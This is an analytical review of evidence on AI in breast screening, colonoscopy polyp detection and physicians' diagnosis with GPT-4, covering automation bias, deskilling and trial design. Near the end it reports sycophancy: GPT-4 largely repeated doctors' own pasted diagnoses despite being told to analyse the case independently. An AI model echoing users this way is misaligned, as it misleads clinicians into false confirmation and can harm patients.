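*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* explains that two readers examine every mammogram in the NHS programme, and arbitration settles any disagreement about recalling the woman. This takes a lot of staff. The paper puts Britain's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028. One appeal of AI is that it might let a programme drop the second reader for most women.

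The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested that idea at four Swedish screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier mammograms.

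The AI group needed 44% fewer readings than double reading would require. This is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so roughly one mammogram in ten had a second reader.

The radiologists in the AI group nevertheless found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and a larger share of the women they recalled had cancer. The result was less certain in an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women. Sánchez reports that the rates then were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

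The researchers waited to count interval cancers because finding more cancers at screening does not show how many the radiologists missed. Interval cancers are breast cancers diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. The reader could have seen some of these on the mammogram, but others grew too fast or were not yet visible.

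Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cases) and 1.76 in the control group (93 cases). They had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of results reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers without mentioning that a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

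Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures count interval cancers as missed. The published rates imply about 338 screen-detected cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the additional cancers found at screening. With 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78.4%.

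The nature of those additional cancers therefore matters. The trial randomly assigned women to two groups of about the same size, so both should have contained similar numbers of women with cancer. Yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the difference may be chance. AI probably found some of the 65 extra cancers earlier than the next screening would have. Others may be overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. A woman with such a cancer has surgery and perhaps radiotherapy that she doesn't need, but her diagnosis still raises the programme's measured sensitivity.

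In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considered a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a small invasive cancer may be a dangerous one found early or one that would have stayed harmless. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or large (38 compared with 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

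### Why the experiments and the trial can both be right

The experiments measured the effect of AI errors, while MASAI measured the overall effect of using AI, including the far more common cases in which it is right. The experiments included frequent errors by design. Dratsch's simulated AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases, and the software in the eye-tracking study had missed 35% of the cancers in the set.

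The net effect on readers' sensitivity depends heavily on how many cancers the AI misses. Suppose readers always lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those cancers, as in the eye-tracking study. If the AI misses 35% of all cancers, readers lose about 11 points overall, and they would have to gain 17 points on the cancers it marks to offset that loss. If it misses 13%, they lose about 4 points overall and would have to gain 5 points on the rest.

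The lower figure is plausible. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers detected at screening but only 45% of interval cancers, so its miss rate across all cancers would be higher than 13%.

MASAI's result is therefore compatible with substantial automation bias. Some of the 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group may have had tumours that a radiologist would have spotted without the false reassurance of a low AI score. These women cannot be identified, because no one read the same mammograms without AI. The trial shows only that the gains from AI outweighed any such losses.

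The trial also gave second readings to the women with the highest risk scores from the software, who had most of the cancers, instead of spreading second readings evenly. An editorial accompanying the Dratsch study had similarly proposed that AI should sort cases in the background.

The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the AI's risk scores and, according to Medical Device Network, wanted the scores to create a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who sees a low score may recall fewer healthy women, and one who sees a high score may look harder. The same kind of influence misled readers in the experiments. It helps as long as the scores are usually right, but when a cancer gets a low score, one radiologist reads the mammogram instead of two, and that radiologist has been told it is low-risk.

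The participants in the experiments also had nothing at stake. Radiologists in a screening programme know that a missed cancer could kill the patient and might lead to a lawsuit, which could make them more careful. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had seen the simulated AI read only ten cases beforehand, all correctly, and had no chance to learn where it was weak.

However, laboratory studies may also understate the problem. Two-thirds of the cases in the eye-tracking study had cancer, so readers had good reason to stay alert. In MASAI's AI group, fewer than one woman in 100 had a known cancer by the end of follow-up. A radiologist who reads low-risk mammograms all day may go weeks without seeing a tumour, and the software's low-risk ratings will almost always be right. Dratsch warned that the repetitiveness of screening could encourage automation bias.

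### Other programmes and other software

MASAI tested one product in one country, and other studies have used AI in different roles. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares it with two of them. In Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, AI-STREAM found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without. ScreenTrustCAD tested AI as a replacement for one of two radiologists. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. On those figures, the remaining radiologist added only about 6% to what the AI would have detected alone, though the AI also changed who did the checking. The review calculates an average across the three studies but advises against using it because they addressed different questions.

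AI also improves detection in colonoscopy, another well-defined visual task. But results from one screening programme may not carry over to another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past NHS mammograms. The system found 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared over the next 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold because the new data differed from the older mammograms.

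A software update can have a similar effect. The newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. This is an improvement, but radiologists would be working with a tool that behaves differently from the one in the trial. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might overlook such changes. She recommended that each hospital regularly repeat its local validation.

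Many Swedish regions have started to use AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that getting started was "a rather low bar", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. That connection can fail. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study at NHS Grampian in Scotland, AI helped find 11 cancers beyond the 106 that routine screening had found among 10,889 women. But a coding error in an old computer system kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the software's rules excluded 1,260 examinations. These women still had routine screening. If a programme uses the AI score to decide who gets a second reader, its staff need to notice when a score is missing.

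## AI in colonoscopy and the evidence on lost skills

Most of the evidence on whether AI erodes doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy. During the procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube out. She mainly looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any she finds.

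The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, give 25% as the minimum in international guidelines. They report that a rate of 35% or more significantly reduces the risk of a cancer appearing between examinations, and that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas.

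Some of those adenomas never appear on the screen because the shape of the bowel hides them. Others appear, but the endoscopist does not recognise them. CADe can help only with the ones that appear. It is a program trained to recognise polyps (growths of any kind, including harmless ones), and it draws a box around anything suspicious in the live video. Some systems also sound an alert. The endoscopist then decides whether the box contains a polyp and whether to remove it.

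### How much CADe helps

Repici and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 685 patients to colonoscopy with or without computer-aided detection (CADe). Sánchez reports that the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 54.8% with CADe and 40.4% without, and that most of the additional adenomas were smaller than 10 mm. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without. The gain was much smaller for advanced growths, the ones most likely to matter, which doctors found in 12.7% of patients with CADe and 11.5% without.

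Newer results vary widely. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025), a Danish trial, found an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. But AI made no difference in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with highly experienced endoscopists. The American Gastroenterological Association's report *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes no significant benefit at expert centres that monitor people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried an AI detection system for three months and dropped it after recording an ADR of 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without.

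Gains in routine practice tend to be smaller than in the early trials. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies, in which the ADR was 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. Advanced adenomas were found at about the same rate with and without AI (5.6% and 5.7%). A study in the United States veterans' health system found higher detection with CADe. But half of the 124 endoscopists who answered its survey thought the software gave too many false alerts, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

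It is also unclear whether raising the ADR with software prevents cancer. Patients of endoscopists with high ADRs have fewer cancers later, probably because those endoscopists inspect the bowel carefully. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, argues that this link may weaken with software, which can raise the ADR by pointing out tiny adenomas without making the inspection more careful. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths with CADe, and that doctors using it remove 11% to 39% more harmless polyps.

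In one conference study, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11% of patients in the "AI era" developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% of earlier patients. But much else may have changed between the two periods. The study's detection rate for advanced adenomas was also below 0.2%, compared with more than 5% in the study of 17,604 colonoscopies, so its records probably left out most of these adenomas.

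The American Gastroenterological Association's draft guideline favoured computer-aided detection (CADe), but after many public comments the final version made no recommendation. The gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique described the change in *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, an interview published by the CODEX group at the University of California, San Francisco.

### The Polish study

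Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how well endoscopists worked without AI once they had become used to it. They used records from four Polish centres in ACCEPT, a trial of computer-aided detection (CADe) in cancer screening. In late 2021 the centres installed a CADe system that switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

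The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The main comparison is between the first two rows of this table, which together cover 1,443 colonoscopies.

| Period | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

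After the centres introduced AI, unassisted adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients instead of 145. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69).

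The adenomas they missed were probably mostly minor. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, and the endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

A commentary in the same journal, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". The study's lead researchers, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, were more cautious. Replying to letters about the study, they described it as hypothesis-generating and said that better studies must establish whether the effect is genuine.

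If using AI makes endoscopists worse at unassisted colonoscopy, earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of CADe. Judging only by the last two rows of the table, AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but detection had been higher than either figure before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials had the same problem, because the doctors performing the unassisted colonoscopies used for comparison had lost skill through using AI. Zhou replies that no one can know this without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's control group had also been using AI.

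### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of centres that did not adopt AI, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity for diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI.

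The age difference between the two groups was too small to explain the 6-point fall in the adenoma detection rate (ADR). The median age was 62 in the first group and 59 in the second. The ADR was 35.6% in patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% in younger patients, so for age alone to explain the fall, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points. The second group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and this should have raised the rate by about half a point.

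Unmeasured differences are harder to dismiss. The researchers did not know why 35% of the patients in the first period and 40% in the second were having a colonoscopy. People from the waiting list might have had fewer adenomas than the centres' usual patients.

Zhou also raises the possibility that the days without AI had an unusual mix of patients, since the paper does not make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned all of them. This cannot be the whole explanation. Combining all 1,382 later colonoscopies, so that it no longer matters who was examined on which day, gives an ADR of 24.0%, still more than 4 points below the earlier figure.

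The most awkward figure for the deskilling explanation is the 25.3% on days with AI. In another trial, the same software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. With similar patients and equally skilled doctors, the ADR on those days should have been about 34%. Doctors who had come to depend on the software should have done worst when it was off and reasonably well when it was on. Instead, detection was below its old level on both kinds of day, which is what would happen if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. (The fall on days with AI was not statistically significant, though a rise to 34% looks very unlikely.)

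Deskilling could still produce this pattern if endoscopists who trust the software inspect the bowel less thoroughly, because the software cannot mark an adenoma that never appears on camera.

Workload may also have contributed, because doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas. The number of diagnostic examinations rose sharply, but the endoscopists had stopped doing screening colonoscopies, so it is unclear whether they were busier overall. Data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera would have helped to settle this, but the researchers had none.

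ADR fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%, and by much less at the two centres that started near 22%. Siddique concluded from the study that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling. But centres with unusually high rates over three months have often been partly lucky, and their rates tend to fall afterwards anyway, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Luck is a weaker explanation for the overall result, since detection fell at all four centres, including those that started low.

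In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but interpret it differently. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist using CADe, for example, might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless if doctors keep the skills they need for when the software fails. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish figures give it little support. If the endoscopists had been exposing more of the bowel while the software checked for polyps, detection on days with AI should have risen.

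### Results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because the Norwegian registry records this without waiting for laboratory results.

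The six experienced endoscopists found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before CADe, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after the researchers removed it. The seven less experienced endoscopists found them in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, respectively. Neither group's detection rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before CADe.

The Norwegian result is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The confidence interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss. The measure also ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, so doctors who missed only very small growths would look worse by the Polish measure but unchanged by the Norwegian one. The Polish data are consistent with this, because the number of advanced adenomas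 had not changed.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling might therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software.

But a Japanese study of doctors who were still using AI found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied one hospital that installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. They compared 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. There were 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The study classed those with an ADR of at least 25% before CADe arrived as high detectors and the rest as low detectors. In the rooms without CADe, high detectors improved over the three years and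 low detectors stayed about the same.

| Study | Endoscopists | When they worked without AI | Unassisted detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On days between AI days | 28.4% → 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After AI was gone | 28.3% → 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | After AI was gone | 31.9% → 36.3% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, excluding novices | In rooms without AI, for three years | No decline |

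An editorial in *Endoscopy*, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, described the Japanese result as reassuring but noted that it came from a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the software. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years. Because the study had no comparison group that never used CADe, it cannot show whether they would have improved more without it.

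In the same Japanese data, doctors in the rooms without CADe found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter to *Endoscopy* attributes this to the software distracting endoscopists with trivial growths. But cancers are usually obvious once they are in view, as Siddique points out, so it seems unlikely that doctors with CADe overlooked more than half of them. The hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random, and despite the matching, the rooms without CADe may have had sicker patients. A randomised trial could settle whether CADe makes doctors miss cancers, which would matter more than a difference of a few points in ADR.

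### Lost skill or less effort

An endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas without AI may have become worse at recognising them or less vigilant in looking for them. A lost skill takes practice to regain, but a less vigilant doctor may only need to know that she is working without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. This describes reduced effort rather than lost skill, although the paper's title refers to deskilling. The researchers also argue that the result was not an ordinary change over time, because experienced endoscopists' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that AI destroyed those skills in three months, which favours reduced effort as the explanation.

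Some experimental evidence suggests that people make less effort when they have AI support. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, people reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support. In the other, by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when CADe was on. Neither experiment shows what happens when doctors know the software is off.

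Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. Such a trial could show whether the decline is real, but finding the cause would require an additional test. For example, researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to six months with or without AI, then test all of them without it, both on ordinary patients and on recorded videos containing known adenomas. The doctors would know they were being scored on the videos. Those who had lost the skill would do worse than the others on both tests, while those who had only become less vigilant would do worse with patients but about as well on the videos.

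The speed of recovery would be another clue. If detection returned to normal on the first day after the hospital removed the software for good, the doctors had probably not lost much skill. The Norwegian study could have measured this speed, but it reported only an average for the whole period after CADe use ended. None of the three studies included a video test.

### Trainees

Experienced endoscopists learned to find adenomas before CADe existed, but trainees may never learn to do it alone, a problem called never-skilling. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) consider this a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*. According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, an editorial on the American veterans' study warned that CADe could become a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until the tool is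 removed.

The most direct test so far found the opposite. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish endoscopists trained with CADe to three trained without it. After at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, each doctor worked without AI, and the researchers examined the next 1,000 cases. The doctors trained with CADe had a higher ADR (35.5% versus 30.3%), found more sessile polyps, which are flat and easy to miss, and took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to inspect the bowel more carefully.

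This would be an example of upskilling, a lasting improvement from working with AI. But although the study covers 6,000 patients, it effectively compares only six doctors. Trainees differ a lot in how many adenomas they find, and the paper cites a range of 14% to 36%. If trainees' rates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, two groups of three, chosen at random and trained identically, would have average rates at least 5 points apart about one time in five. The researchers also did not assign the trainees at random, so the better ones might have ended up with the newer equipment.

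In the Norwegian study, the seven less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while using CADe, but the improvement did not clearly last after they stopped. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so it provides little evidence about trainees who use CADe from their first patient.

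There is even less evidence from other specialties. Sánchez's review covered diagnosis across medicine, but of the nine studies it appraised in detail, only the Polish one examined skill retention. Oettl and colleagues describe radiology residents who made fewer errors in scoring lung disease with an AI tool and agreed with one another 22% more. They call this upskilling, but the residents were using the tool at the time. Showing that they had learned something would require testing them again without it.

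### When lost skill harms patients

A doctor's weaker unassisted performance does no direct harm while the software is working and makes up for it. The obvious danger is an outage or a move to a hospital without CADe, and how much this matters depends on how often she works without the software. Suppose an endoscopist had an ADR of 28% before her hospital bought CADe, and now has 34% with it and 22% without it. The gain and the loss are both 6 points, so her patients are better off overall if the software is on for more than half of her colonoscopies. The loss from a few days of outages a year would be small compared with the gain on all the other days.

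If the 25.3% adenoma detection rate in the Polish study's AI-assisted colonoscopies reflects a real loss of skill, patients would be worse off than before the hospital bought the software, even if the software never failed.

Skill also matters for cases that the software handles badly. In the study of 17,604 colonoscopies, AI did not increase the detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer. Pedersen and colleagues note that abnormal tissue can look different in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and that their CADe system may not have been trained on images of such tissue. An endoscopist who has come to rely on the software to mark lesions may miss abnormalities like these every time. Budzyń and colleagues did not count serrated lesions in their ADR, but in their reply to the letters they agreed that deskilling could be worse for these lesions because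 finding them takes more mental effort.

Finally, endoscopists need skill to check the software's output. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite Troya's finding that people using CADe more often mistook normal bowel lining for a polyp. A false box usually does little harm, perhaps leading to an unnecessary removal and a laboratory test, though removing a polyp carries some risk. An adenoma that the software fails to mark is more dangerous, as is the case with unmarked tumours in mammograms.

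### Remedies

The most common proposal is regular work without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees, along with formal tests of competence and special teaching on serrated lesions. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for qualified doctors too, either with patients or in simulations. Siddique thinks experienced endoscopists may need to practise with the AI off.

None of the three colonoscopy studies was designed to test whether regular work without AI preserves skill, but the Polish endoscopists were effectively already working this way. After their centres introduced AI, they performed 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies in the study without it, and the researchers found the decline in detection in those procedures. If the decline was real, frequent work without AI did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also divided their time between rooms with and without CADe,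 and their unassisted detection did not decline. Planned practice sessions with feedback might work better than ordinary work with the software off, but this would need to be tested.

Based on the pooled trials, switching the software off would also mean that doctors find adenomas in about eight fewer of every 100 patients. Training on recorded videos would avoid this, but doctors would not get practice in steering the camera to see the whole lining.

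Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, which would reveal a problem that an overall ADR hides. A hospital would need about 800 unassisted colonoscopies before introducing AI and another 800 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unassisted ADR from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 each before and 34 after. An audit could therefore detect such a fall in a large department or over several years, but it would rarely show that a particular doctor was getting worse.

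The simplest safeguard for trainees would be to withhold CADe until they reach a minimum ADR without it. No one has compared this with training that uses CADe from the start. If the result from Orzeszko and colleagues is right, the delay would make them worse endoscopists. A trial could test this by randomly assigning several dozen trainees to one approach or the other, then measuring everyone's performance without AI.

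## Physicians diagnosing with language models

A large language model will suggest a diagnosis for any patient a doctor can describe in words, whereas colonoscopy software only marks polyps. The model explains each suggestion fluently, whether or not the suggestion is right. Most trials of doctors working with these models use vignettes, which are written summaries of a patient's history, examination and test results.

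### Access to GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 experiment in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. Half of the physicians could use OpenAI's GPT-4, then available through ChatGPT Plus, alongside their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only the usual sources. The vignettes had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

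For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to marked each answer out of 19. The possible diagnoses and findings were worth 15 points, and the final diagnosis and next steps were worth four.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. The researchers also ran each case through GPT-4 three times themselves, and the model alone had a median score of 92%.

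The doctors may never have seen the answers that scored 92%. The researchers got those answers by giving the model the full text of each case and a prompt (the instructions given to the model) that they had refined over several attempts. The doctors had no training in prompting, and 14 of the 50 had used ChatGPT no more than once. Goh and colleagues offer these differences as an explanation and suggest that hospitals could supply ready-made prompts.

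Some doctors may also have seen good suggestions and dismissed them. The scoring may have overstated GPT-4's advantage. Doctors get no points for boxes they leave blank, and with about nine minutes per case they will probably leave some blank, whereas GPT-4 fills every box in seconds. Part of the gap could therefore come from how thoroughly each wrote down the evidence.

Goh and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, so the difference could be due to chance.

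Sánchez describes Goh's study as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning and concludes that AI has improved doctors' performance in narrow detection tasks but not in this kind of diagnosis. Other trials suggest that this is too pessimistic. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested the same version of ChatGPT as Goh's study, at about the same time, on 92 physicians. They answered questions about how to manage the patients in five vignettes, where there was often no clear right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

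### A set procedure

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh's vignettes and scoring but changed how the doctors worked with the model. The model was still GPT-4, but with a long prompt that the researchers had written. After a doctor pasted in a case, the model produced five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. It could then make a table comparing its diagnoses with the doctor's, with the evidence for and against each. The doctor could ask it questions before submitting her final answers.

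The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 70 American physicians. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians wrote down their answers first, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and revised them after reading its response.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
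| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| AI alone | 87% |

With AI, the doctors scored 9.9 points higher than on their first answers (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) when the AI went first and 6.8 points higher (4.0 to 9.6) when it went second. Their scores with AI did not differ significantly from the AI's own.

Everett and colleagues credit the new procedure, because GPT-4 alone had scored about as well in Goh's trial, where it hardly helped the doctors. But no one in the new trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so this conclusion rests on comparing two trials a year apart. The doctors in the new trial also had more practice with generative AI, which 27 of the 70 used at least weekly, compared with 8 of the 50 in Goh's. A member of the research team also showed the doctors in the new trial how to enter a case. The two results are less contradictory than they look, since a gain of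 6.8 points lies within the earlier trial's confidence interval.

Another weakness is that the 75% baseline comes from the first drafts of the doctors who later revised their answers with AI. A doctor who expects to revise may put less effort into the first draft, and a second look at a case sometimes improves an answer even without advice. A group that revised its answers without AI would have shown how much of the gain came from the second look.

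Among the doctors who saw the AI's opinion second, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Eight of the rises were from no points to full marks, and 11 of the 12 falls were by a single point. The ratio of rises to falls was better than Goddard found among British general practitioners, whose prescribing software improved about five decisions for every two it made worse.

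However, Everett and colleagues did not assess whether the 12 worse answers could have harmed a patient. In this group, 97% of the doctors said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, so some of those whose answers got worse must have become more confident.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found a similar benefit in a more realistic setting. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of 140 consultations with AI support and 65% of 120 without it. The adjusted gain was 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6).

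Doctors with AI therefore seem to do better than doctors without it, but they do not reliably outperform the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found the same mixed results, though they call the evidence "preliminary yet highly uncertain". Under the review model described earlier, the doctors in Everett's trial probably caught some of GPT-4's mistakes but overturned at least as many of its good answers.

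This result does not show that a hospital could do without doctors. Clinicians had already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen which facts to include in each vignette. Goh and colleagues warn against interpreting their result as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

### Whose opinion comes first

A common recommendation for preventing anchoring is that doctors form their own view before they consult the AI. Sánchez includes this step in "calibrated reliance", in which the clinician then treats the AI's output as one more piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement.

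Everett's trial does not support this advice. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3 points higher overall, which could be due to chance, and 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The doctors who saw the AI first may have done better because it influenced them more. GPT-4 alone outscored the unassisted doctors by 12 points on these vignettes, so doctors who moved closer to its answers would tend to score higher. The same influence would hurt their performance when the model was wrong. The researchers did not plant any errors in the advice, so the trial cannot show which order is safer when the model is wrong. If doctors who commit to an answer first are better at catching AI errors, a hospital might reasonably accept a slightly lower average score.

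Doctors' answers also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of 58 AI responses with the diagnoses doctors had written for the same vignettes. All three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared on the model's list 3% of the time when the model received only the case, and 48% of the time when the doctor also pasted in her answers. The prompt instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering her answers.

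The researchers connect this to sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with their users, which may arise because developers train models to give responses that people like. A doctor who has settled on three wrong diagnoses might find all three on the AI's list and take this as a confirming second opinion, even though the model has largely repeated her own diagnoses.

This problem should be fairly easy to reduce. The software could save the doctor's answers, send the model only the case, and then compare her answers with the model's. The doctor would still commit to her answers before seeing the model's, and the model's would be independent of hers.

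### Planted errors

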